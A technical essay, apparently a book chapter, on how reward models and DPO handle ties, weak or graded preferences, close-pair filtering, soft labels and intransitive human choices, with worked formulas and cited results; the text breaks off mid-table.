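Ordinary DPO requires a winner for every pair. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in the DPO loss with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, keeping DPO's implicit margin as d. Training on a pair with a winner still raises the margin. A tied pair has the loss −log P(tie), which moves the margin toward zero, whether it is positive or negative. At a margin of 1, with the settings used in the table above, the slope of this loss is 0.37 for Rao-Kupper and 0.12 for Davidson, compared with 0.23 for the half-win loss.

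The tie loss has zero gradient when the margin is zero. Since DPO starts with every margin at zero, a tied pair has no effect until training on other pairs has moved its margin. This helps explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who trained models on data with increasing proportions of ties. Their tie-aware version of DPO had its clearest advantage over ordinary DPO when the data consisted only of ties. In that case the tie loss should leave the model almost unchanged, so the comparison shows that training on forced labels for near-equal pairs did harm. It doesn't show that the model learned anything from the ties.

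Chen and colleagues ran tests on translation and summarization. For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, a program that scores translations against a reference, ranked them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the nominal winner. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with DPO on all the human comparisons. Then, for each post, they treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin as a tie. About 15% of the pairs became ties.

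Adding the tied pairs, labeled with their nominal winners, to the training data for ordinary DPO made the results worse on all three test sets at nearly every distance from the reference model. The two tie-aware versions, trained on the same pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

Training on ties keeps the model closer to the reference model because, when people choose each of two answers half the time, the ideal DPO model keeps the reference model's odds between them. Suppose the reference model is ten times as likely to give one answer as the other. A tie label then trains the model to keep that ten-to-one ratio, rather than to make the two answers equally likely.

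The margins on new Chinese-English translations, with β at 0.1, show how training without ties affects close pairs. The last two columns give the share of pairs that each model's margins correctly classify as clear or tied. The bottom row uses Davidson's formula for this classification, and the other rows use Rao and Kupper's.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs, mean ± SD | Margin on tied pairs, mean ± SD | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified |
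|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

The model trained without ties usually assigns an extreme margin to two translations of nearly equal quality. A margin of 13 in either direction means near certainty that one translation is better. Adding ties to the training data removes most of this overconfidence, even with ordinary DPO, and the tie-aware losses reduce it further.

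These ties were identified from BLEURT scores for translations and a DPO model's margins for summaries, not from human judgments. Two translations with the same BLEURT score may read quite differently to a person, and a small DPO margin may reflect contradictory labels instead of similar summaries. BLEURT was also used to evaluate the finished translations, so the translation results show how well a model can learn from pairs that BLEURT can't separate. Chen et al. and Liu et al. both name the lack of ties declared by people as a limitation.

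### Ties that people declared

Work on video has since supplied some. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos. For each pair, the annotators picked a winner or declared a tie on visual quality, on motion and on fit to the prompt. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model gave many of the tied pairs in a validation set large margins, as if people had clearly preferred one video. A Rao-Kupper model with θ at 5 kept the ties close to zero and still gave large margins to pairs with a winner. (The printed formula for "A preferred" attaches θ to the wrong video, so anyone implementing it should use the one above.)

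The 2024 papers lacked this result, which agrees with their findings. It is weaker evidence about which tie model to use, because the Rao-Kupper loss is designed to pull the score difference between tied items toward zero, and the half-win loss would do so too. *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the same model to three-way human choices, also for video and also with the threshold parameter fixed at 5. At that value, the model assumes that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time on every prompt.

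*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies the half-win loss to ties constructed from pass/fail labels. Annotators label each video separately, and they agree more on these labels than on comparisons (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.35). Any two passing videos count as a tie, even if they come from different prompts, but two failing videos do not, because one may be much worse than the other. Some passing videos are surely much worse than others too, but the method deliberately ignores these differences to stop the reward model from giving a few passing videos very high scores that a video generator could learn to chase. These ties therefore reflect what the developer wants from the reward, even where an annotator might prefer one of the two videos.

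For text, most of the human ties come from Arena, where visitors can also reject both answers. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, extended Rao and Kupper's model to cover that vote. They imagine a third, "bad" competitor with a fixed score of zero. Let φ_A and φ_B be e raised to the two models' scores on a prompt, and let λ play the part of θ:

$$P(A)=\frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A+\lambda\varphi_B+1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+\varphi_A+\varphi_B}$$

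The formula for B mirrors that for A, and a tie takes the remaining probability. With λ at 3 and both scores at 2, the model predicts a tie 45% of the time and a rejection of both answers 6% of the time. With both scores at −2, it predicts a tie 4% of the time and a rejection of both 79% of the time, although the margin is zero in both cases. A reward model could use the same formula for individual answers, and would learn to score two terrible answers low even if annotators never compared either with a good one.

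A direct comparison of the half-win, Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses on text answers that annotators themselves called ties is still hard to find.

### Whether one tie parameter is enough

All these models assume that ties become rarer as the margin grows. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds this pattern in Arena votes. Across pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the margin was −0.575. But when Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, they found that close ratings hardly made a tie more likely.

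The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If equal chatbots tie 35% of the time, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that a gap of 100 Elo points lowers the tie rate only to about 33%. That drop is very hard to detect in single votes but shows up when hundreds are averaged. For very unequal opponents, the model predicts a visible drop, to 26% at a gap of 200 points, but Tang and colleagues found a relative drop of only 4–11% in the most unequal tenth of contests.

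Prompts affect the tie rate. For equally good answers, the rise in draws from 35% to 48% on the easiest questions corresponds to θ rising from 2.1 to 2.8. A model with a single θ can explain the extra ties only by moving the scores closer together. Frick and colleagues therefore let the tie parameter depend on the prompt. They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and produce a score for each of 130 chatbots and, in one version, a tie parameter. Prompt-specific predictions were much better than those from Arena's overall ranking, but the scores also varied with the prompt, so it isn't clear how much the variable tie parameter contributes.

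Ameli and colleagues tested the single tie parameter most directly. In their Arena data, 20.4% of votes were ties, and both classic models missed the observed tie rates by more than 10%. They then gave each pair of chatbots its own threshold. Estimating 3,455 thresholds separately would risk overfitting, so they calculated each one by adding contributions from the two chatbots, with up to 20 parameters per chatbot.

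On the votes used for fitting, the typical error in the number of ties per pair fell from 104 to 17 with 20 parameters per chatbot. On held-out votes, the error was 67 with a single threshold, 32 with 10 parameters per chatbot and 66 with 20, so overfitting had erased the largest version's advantage. The average loss per vote fell only from 1.0095 to 1.0055 with 10 parameters. More flexible thresholds thus greatly improve predictions of the number of ties between chatbots that people have compared thousands of times, but only slightly improve predictions of a single vote. Reward models are usually trained on one comparison per pair, so more flexible thresholds would help them less.

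These thresholds vary by chatbot, but not by annotator or prompt. Two chatbots may tie often because both tend to get easy questions right or because they write in the same style, and the thresholds would include the effect of either cause.

There is less evidence on annotators. *BayesJudge* (2026) converts ratings of summaries into comparisons and finds ties in 15.9% of experts' judgments and 13.9% of crowdworkers'. It concludes that the two groups interpret the tie option similarly, but neither group had a tie option, and the ties were derived from each person's scores. The similar averages for three experts and five crowdworkers could also hide large differences within each group.

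Such differences would matter because a model with a single θ treats all annotators' labels alike. For example, a decisive annotator with θ at 1.2 calls a tie on 9% of equal pairs, and a cautious one with θ at 9 does so on 80%. At a true margin of 1, the decisive annotator declares A the winner 3 times as often as B, and the cautious one 5.9 times as often. A win from the cautious annotator is therefore stronger evidence, while a tie from the same person gives little information.

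If a developer records who made each judgment and each annotator has judged enough pairs, the developer can estimate a threshold for each annotator and check whether these thresholds predict ties in held-out labels. Labels from a later week are a good choice for this check, because an annotator's threshold may drift, as Jastrow's confidence did when he changed weights.

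## Discarding, grading and softening weak labels

Few text datasets contain ties that people declared. Developers mostly have pairs in which an annotator picked a winner, perhaps with little conviction, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss treats that winner as certain. A soft label replaces the winner with a probability p that an annotator would choose answer A. With d for the reward margin of A over B, the loss becomes

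$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so training raises the margin when the predicted choice probability is below p and lowers it when the prediction is above p. The loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of p, which is 0.20 for p = 0.55 and 2.20 for p = 0.9. A hard label has p = 1, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. The table gives the upward push on the margin, p − σ(d), where negative values mean a downward push.

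| Current margin | Hard label for A | Soft label, p = 0.9 | Soft label, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.43 |

Hard labels are not biased in themselves. If 55 people choose A and 45 choose B, their hard labels have the same average effect on training as 100 soft labels of 0.55. But most pairs have only one label. At a margin of zero, that label produces a gradient of 0.50 when the correct size is 0.05, and 45% of the time the gradient points in the wrong direction. Other pairs can correct this only if the reward model learns what the pairs have in common instead of memorizing each label.

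### Discarding close pairs

The simplest remedy is to discard weak labels. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta asked annotators to grade each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. It used only pairs with the top two grades for reward modeling and DPO.

Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a procedure that avoids forming close pairs. In the later stage of training, the language model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is paired with the lowest-scoring one. But if all the answers are about equally good, the gap between the top and bottom scores mostly reflects the reward model's errors, and DPO still trains on the pair as if one answer were clearly better. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of company practice, found no information on whether Alibaba also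 filters its human comparisons.

Newer projects still differ in which pairs they drop. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to read documents, filters out pairs with very small score differences and sets no upper limit. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) ranks pairs by how much more probable the chosen answer is than the rejected one under the reference model, then keeps the central 95% and drops both extremes.

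In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for discarding close pairs. They compare the loss on a hard label with the loss on the true choice probability p, which differ by (1 − p) times the margin for a single pair. They square this difference, average it over the dataset, and conclude that the error is smallest when choice probabilities are high and similar across pairs.

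The derivation averages the two factors separately, which is valid only if they are unrelated, but Lin and colleagues compute p from the margin. If p = σ(d), the difference is largest, at 0.28, for a margin of about 1.3 and zero for a perfectly even pair, so by this measure the closest pairs do no harm. The conclusion is easier to defend with slopes. The slope for a hard label differs from the correct one by 1 − p, and among pairs whose labeled winner is the favorite, that error is largest when the choice is even.

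Their experiments don't depend on the derivation. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, ranked the training pairs by absolute margin, and trained new reward models on the 40–90% with the largest margins. They then trained language models with these rewards. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers to 512 prompts with the answers that annotators had chosen.

| Model | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
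|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The gains are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues report the best of several subset sizes, chosen using the same test that measured the gains. Still, gains of ten points are too large to be luck on 512 prompts, and the filter beat random subsets at nearly every size. Keeping too little data hurt performance, and they suggest this was because the reward models learned an oversimplified preference.

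Their accuracy results are less favorable. On held-out pairs, the filtered reward models picked the chosen answer about as often as the others, but their predicted accuracy was higher. Lin and colleagues count this as an improvement, but higher confidence without higher accuracy is an improvement only if the models were underconfident before.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They score every pair with a model already trained by DPO and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. They argue that the DPO loss is steepest on such pairs, so the model learns most from them. But a steep slope only shows that a label has a large influence, and the slope would be just as steep if the annotator had chosen at random.

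Qi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Reward models trained on the selected 10% of pairs always beat those trained on a random 10%, but on three of the four datasets their overall accuracy was lower than that of models trained on all the data. On one dataset, accuracy on reasoning problems was 61% with the selected pairs and 84% with the full set. With DPO, by contrast, models trained on the selected pairs roughly matched or beat those trained on the full set on every dataset, and their win rate was about one percentage point higher than that of models trained on random pairs.

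The two filters treat the sign of the margin differently, which may explain much of the conflict. Lin and colleagues use the absolute margin, while Qi and colleagues keep the sign, so their method first selects the pairs whose labels the scoring model most strongly contradicts. A model has most to learn from these pairs if the labels are reliable, but otherwise many of the labels will be wrong. Three of Qi and colleagues' datasets have labels from automatic scoring, which is at least fairly consistent. In Anthropic's data, GPT-4 rejected most of the labels on the pairs with the most negative margins. Lin and colleagues' filter keeps such pairs too, because their absolute margins are large. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest absolute margins instead, their reward models did worse than chance. But Qi and colleagues report competitive results on Anthropic's data, so label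 quality can't be the whole explanation.

Other comparisons suggest that the choice of filter matters less than the amount of data. *LIONs* (2024) tested several filters, including one that dropped pairs with small score differences, and found that training on ten times as much data beat all of them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), two ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave almost the same results when 20% or 40% were removed. Removing the closest 90% sharply reduced performance.

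The gap between two answers may also be the wrong thing to select for. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, even when the gap stayed the same, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. A filter for wide gaps may therefore work mainly because it selects pairs with good chosen answers. If so, discarding a close pair of excellent answers would remove useful training data.

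### Margins from strength labels

Meta's earlier models used the annotators' grades instead of discarding the weak ones. *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a number m, which depends on the grade, from the reward margin inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

A larger m requires a larger gap between the scores before the loss becomes small. Meta tried a small set of values (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model on each grade.

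| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was about half a point, mostly on pairs that were already easy. But the scores also became more extreme and split into two clusters, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift.

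The margin m spreads the scores because it raises the score difference that minimizes the loss. Suppose annotators grade a certain kind of pair "significantly better" every time, but 80% of them favor A and 20% favor B. The ordinary loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.39, which correctly predicts that 80% favor A. With m = 1 the best difference is 2.15, which predicts 90%, and with m = 3 it is 4.10, which predicts 98%. A model trained with the margin therefore gives too little weight to the annotators who favored B. Meta's own accuracies suggest much smaller differences between grades than the large margins imply. A calibrated model that is right 79.1%, 66.9%, 59.8% and 54.5% of the time would give typical score differences of about 1.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

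Later tests found small or no gains. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) used GPT-4 to grade Anthropic's pairs and raised accuracy by about a point. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of ten reward models on the same data and used the averages as margins. This helped on the dataset as a whole but only slightly on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the scores already differed widely. Meta removed the margin from Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as its data grew. According to Lambert, most developers still reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser.

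Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA dropped the 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, then compared the margin loss with a simpler scaled loss on the same remaining pairs. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

| Loss | Reward model accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy when training began from a model of helpfulness ratings | Arena-Hard score after DPO |
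|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% | 52.9 |

The scaled loss produced the most accurate reward models. Among the language models trained with DPO, Arena-Hard scores differed by far less than the uncertainty in each score, which was about three points.

Scaling moves the best margin only when one side gives stronger grades than the other. If two annotators call A slightly better and one calls B much better, the total weights are 2 for A and 3 for B, and the reward model learns to favor B. That may be what a developer wants, but it turns a majority vote into a vote weighted by intensity, and people who habitually give strong grades gain influence.

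### Smoothing and soft labels

Label smoothing needs no grades. It replaces every hard label with the same soft one, for example 0.9 for the recorded winner and 0.1 for the loser:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

With ε at 0.1, a single label no longer pushes the margin beyond 2.20. The same limit applies to the two interchangeable questions about running and to the pair in which one answer reveals a singer's address, so smoothing is too weak for the first pair and too strong for the second.

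Label smoothing also shrinks margins that were correct. If 90% of annotators choose A, smoothing lowers the average target from 0.9 to 0.82 and the best margin from 2.20 to 1.52. On average, this is the same as flipping a tenth of the labels at random. Shen and colleagues' reward models stayed fairly accurate even with more flips than that.

A soft label for each pair avoids this uniformity, but it requires estimating the probability for that pair. Lin and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 judgments when the pair is fairly even. With three or four votes, the observed share is a poor estimate. If all four votes agree, p = 1 and the margin is again unlimited. A common correction adds one imaginary vote to each side, so that four out of four becomes 5/6 and one out of one becomes 2/3.

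In *Diverging Preferences*, reward models trained on every annotator's label were slightly less accurate at picking the preferred response than those trained on the majority label. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and soft labels are mainly meant to improve the size of the margin between scores.

A model can also supply the probabilities. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes work by Lee and colleagues that used collected preference probabilities directly as targets. Wang and colleagues took their probabilities from the ten averaged reward models. They found that a reward model trained on the strongest pairs alone soon overfitted, with its loss falling on the training data and rising on new data. Soft labels slowed the overfitting, and combining them with margins worked particularly well on these pairs. The risk is circularity, because if all ten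 models favor replies that open with "Sure", the soft labels will teach the next model to favor them too.

### The squared loss of IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced as an alternative to DPO, changes the loss instead of the label. It uses the same probability ratios ρ as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

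Training with the squared loss raises the log-ratio to a finite target, 1/(2β), and lowers it if it goes further. If a share p of annotators prefer A and the rest prefer B, the best value is the average of the targets in the two directions, (2p − 1)/(2β). For DPO, the best value is the log-odds of p divided by β. The table shows how much each method would increase the odds of A over B, relative to the reference model, with β at 0.1.

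| Share of labels for A | DPO multiplies the odds by | IPO multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 |

IPO limits the damage from weak labels much more, especially on pairs with one uncontradicted label, but it doesn't distinguish the close pairs among these from the clear ones. A single label on the running pair has the same target, 148, as a single label on the pair about the singer's address.

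### What "slightly better" is worth

A grade could tell the two apart. The simplest form of ordinal feedback, which uses ordered grades as training data, gives each grade its own soft label, such as 0.6 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better". Nobody has measured these numbers, though they look like probabilities. A person who answers "slightly better" might notice the same small advantage every time, as people do with a corrected typo, in which case the choice probability is close to 1. The same grade might equally come from someone who would choose the other answer tomorrow, in which case the probability is close to one half.

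A developer can measure the difference by repeating some comparisons and counting, for each grade, how often the second judgment favors the same answer. In the small study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the second judgment agreed 59% of the time for "slightly better" and 74% for "much better". A reliable estimate would need about 1,000 repeats per grade. The repeats should come from the same annotators if the reward model is meant to represent individuals, and from different annotators if it is meant to represent the whole pool.

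The repeat rate is the best guess about a pair when its single grade is the only information. As a training target it can be too cautious, because the reward model also sees contrary labels on similar pairs. Suppose annotators choose A in 71% of judgments and always say "slightly better". Two judgments will then match 59% of the time. If every label has a target of 0.59 for its winner, the average target for A is

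$$0.71\times0.59 + 0.29\times0.41 \approx 0.54$$

The reward model would learn a margin of about 0.15 instead of 0.90, because the uncertainty counts twice. Hard labels would give the right average here, as long as the model doesn't memorize them. The best target is probably between the repeat rate and 1, depending on how much the model memorizes. A developer can find it by training with several values for each grade and keeping the ones that best predict a held-out set of second judgments.

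### Ranking preferences by strength

Another option is to use only the order of the grades. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collects judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the method sets the minimum margin of A over B to the current margin of C over D.

*ResponseRank* does this without asking anyone to compare preferences. It sorts comparisons by a signal of strength, such as response time, with the fastest first. Reward margins are then trained to reproduce the order with the Plackett-Luce model, which here ranks comparisons instead of answers. For k comparisons with margins d₁ to d_k, from strongest to weakest, the probability of the observed order is

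$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{d_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{d_i}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero, which is always ranked last, so the winner in each real comparison must score higher than the loser. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With two comparisons whose margins are 2 and 1, the probability is 49% for the order that puts the larger margin first and 22% for the reverse.

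Some annotators are slower than others. *ResponseRank* accounts for this by ranking each annotator's comparisons separately, so someone who takes twice as long on every comparison produces the same order. On MultiPref, it also groups comparisons by length, but neither step removes the effect of a distraction or an unfamiliar subject.

In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, the method matched an ordinary reward model using 61–83% as much data. The advantage was largest when the times contained no noise. Mixing all annotators in one ranking removed most of the benefit, and converting response times directly into margins did worse than ignoring them.

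The results on real preferences were mixed. The researchers trained reward models on 30 different splits of MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons from other sources.

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points better than Bradley-Terry |
| The annotator's own grade, clear or slight | 0.6 points better, within the range of chance |
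| Response time | No useful signal |

The researchers suspect that response times failed because annotators also had to write justifications and grade several qualities, which took time unrelated to the choice. Annotator agreement worked well, and the method using it matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But each of those pairs had four labels, so the method wouldn't save labels for a developer who would otherwise collect one per pair. Random rankings also improved accuracy on MultiPref, though not on RewardBench 2, so part of the gain on MultiPref comes from the ranking loss rather than from information about preference strength.

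*ResponseRank* discards ties, although a tie is the clearest sign of a weak preference. A ranking of comparisons by strength is also a hard label. If one comparison always ranks above another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their margins grows, no matter how small the real difference in strength is.

### When to keep close pairs

Discarding weak labels is most attractive when data are plentiful. Llama 2's reward model matched only 54.5% of the labels in the weakest grade, so each of those labels adds much more noise than information. Discarding them saves computing time but not annotation costs, because the developer has already paid for the judgments that showed the pairs were close.

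Pairs with a clear winner become rarer as models improve. Over 14 weekly batches of Llama 2 data, the share of pairs in the weakest grade rose sharply because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers. A developer who drops these pairs trains on clear differences that the current model's answers rarely show. Meta had a related problem with Llama 3's coding examples, which were single answers rather than pairs. It first kept only answers that earlier versions of the model rated as perfect, but this removed too many difficult prompts and lowered benchmark results.

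Filtering by a reward model's margins may also remove pairs on which annotators firmly disagree, and a developer could use those pairs to learn where users want different things.

How much the treatment of close pairs matters depends on what the reward model is for. A developer who uses it only to select the best of several answers needs it to rank them correctly, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that training without close pairs does little harm to the ranking. In reinforcement learning and DPO, the size of the margin also matters, and Chen and colleagues' translation model showed that training on clear pairs alone can produce extreme margins on close pairs. For these uses it makes more sense to keep close pairs, with calibrated soft labels or a tie loss, so that the model has examples of when not to change the odds between two answers.

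Developers who discard close pairs from training should still keep them in the test set. Llama 2's reward model was right on 79.1% of pairs with the strongest preference grade and 62.5% of pairs overall, so testing it on the strongest grade alone would have overstated its overall accuracy by almost 17 percentage points.

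## Cycles in one person's choices

Reward models can't represent a cycle, in which someone picks answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. Collecting more labels will average cycles out if they are random mistakes, but not if they come from how a person compares answers. Psychologists have argued over these two explanations since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported that some people chose in cycles week after week.

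### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles that each paid one prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize in dollars but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the discs of neighboring gambles looked nearly alike. Tversky expected some people to overlook these small differences and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between gambles a and e and choose the one with the better chance of winning.

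He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for the expected pattern by having them compare the four neighboring pairs and the extreme pair three times each. Only the eight who showed it continued. Over five weekly sessions, they judged all ten pairs 20 times each. The pairs were mixed with decoys, and the students could not call a tie.

The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky counted the violations as significant for five of them. Afterwards, the participants were almost certain their choices had been transitive.

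Tversky's second experiment is closer to judging text. Students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students who seemed prone to cycles, estimated how large a difference in ability had to be to decide each student's choice, and created new applicants around that threshold. The students' majority choices cycled in 30.7% of triads (sets of three applicants), compared with 19.9% expected if their preferences were transitive. But each student judged each pair only three times, and random choices would have produced cycles in 25% of triads.

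### The lexicographic semiorder

Tversky explained the cycles with a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. A person compares two options on the most important attribute and picks the better one if the difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, they choose by the next attribute. An ordinary semiorder never produces a cycle, because differences below its threshold leave the person indifferent. Tversky's rule can produce one because the person decides those cases by the second attribute, and may pick the option that is slightly worse on the first.

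Suppose a language model writes three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Factual errors | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 words |
| B | 2 | 200 words |
| C | 1 | 300 words |

An annotator might pick the more accurate of two answers if they differ by at least two errors, and the shorter one otherwise. This annotator picks answer A over B and B over C because the shorter answer has only one more error, but picks C over A because C has two fewer errors. The annotator would make these choices every time and could defend each one. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all three choices gives the answers equal scores, since each has won once and lost once, so it predicts a 50% chance for each choice.

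The result is worse if nobody has compared A with C. The two remaining labels both favor the shorter answer, so the reward model ranks A first and C last. Tversky describes a car buyer who adds one accessory after another because each costs little next to the price of the car. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car but would rather have the basic model for $2,089. Similarly, if each round of training compares answers that differ by a single error, annotators could favor the slightly shorter answer every time and end up with answers they would reject in favor of the original ones.

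People can also cycle without overlooking anything. In Tversky's more general model, a person compares options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage, and adds up the advantages. Suppose one fewer error is worth 1 point, two fewer are worth 4, and every 100 words saved is worth 1.5. A is 100 words shorter than B but has one more error, so A wins by 1.5 to 1. B beats C in the same way. But C has two fewer errors than A and is only 200 words longer, so C beats A by 4 to 3. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive choices only if every advantage is proportional to the difference.

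He expected people to judge options as wholes when they see them one at a time, but annotators usually see two answers together.

### Cycles that arise by chance

Someone who compares three answers in pairs, judging each pair once at random, produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. Cycles remain common when the answers differ in quality. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75%, and A over C 90%. The chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, also 5.6%. So 11.25% of these triads are cyclic, although a single set of scores generated every choice.

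| A over B, and B over C | A over C | Triads that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11.25% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2% |

A raw count of cycles is therefore not a measure of intransitive preference. It mostly reflects how close the answers are.

The direction of the cycles is more informative, but it isn't decisive either. Under the Bradley-Terry model both directions are equally common, while Tversky's participants cycled only in the predicted direction. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example in which errors alone make one direction much more common. Someone always prefers A to B to C, but chooses wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. (The last pair might be harder because its options differ in more ways.) This person picks A over B, B over C and C over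 A in 24.3% of triads, and makes the opposite cycle in only 0.7%.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's count

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the standard count of cycles in 1940. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to rankings made by language models. For n answers with every pair compared once, let s_i be the number of comparisons that answer i wins. The number of cyclic triads is

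$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all triads. The sum counts the transitive ones, because each transitive triad has exactly one answer that beats the other two. The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the highest possible number of cyclic triads among n answers. T_max is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. If five answers win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, there is 10 − 9 = 1 cyclic triad. The maximum is 5, so ζ is 0.8.

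That looks high, but someone who chooses by coin flip scores 0.5 on average with five answers. The average is 0.75 with three answers and 0.25 with ten, so coefficients for different numbers of answers aren't comparable. Tversky also points out that as the number of options grows, the largest possible share of cyclic triads falls toward 25%, the share expected from coin flips. With many options, a person who cycles as much as possible therefore has about the same share as one who chooses at random.

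The number of cycles a single slip creates also depends on which pair of items is reversed. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of someone who ranks 102 items perfectly except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, and 100 if they are the best and the worst.

### Moving between transitive orders

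Repeating the judgments makes a chance cycle less likely, but even a reliable cycle in someone's majority choices may come from preferences that are transitive at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. The professor teaches in a different building each day, so the places' order by distance changes, and the majority choices across days can form a cycle.

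| Day | Nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
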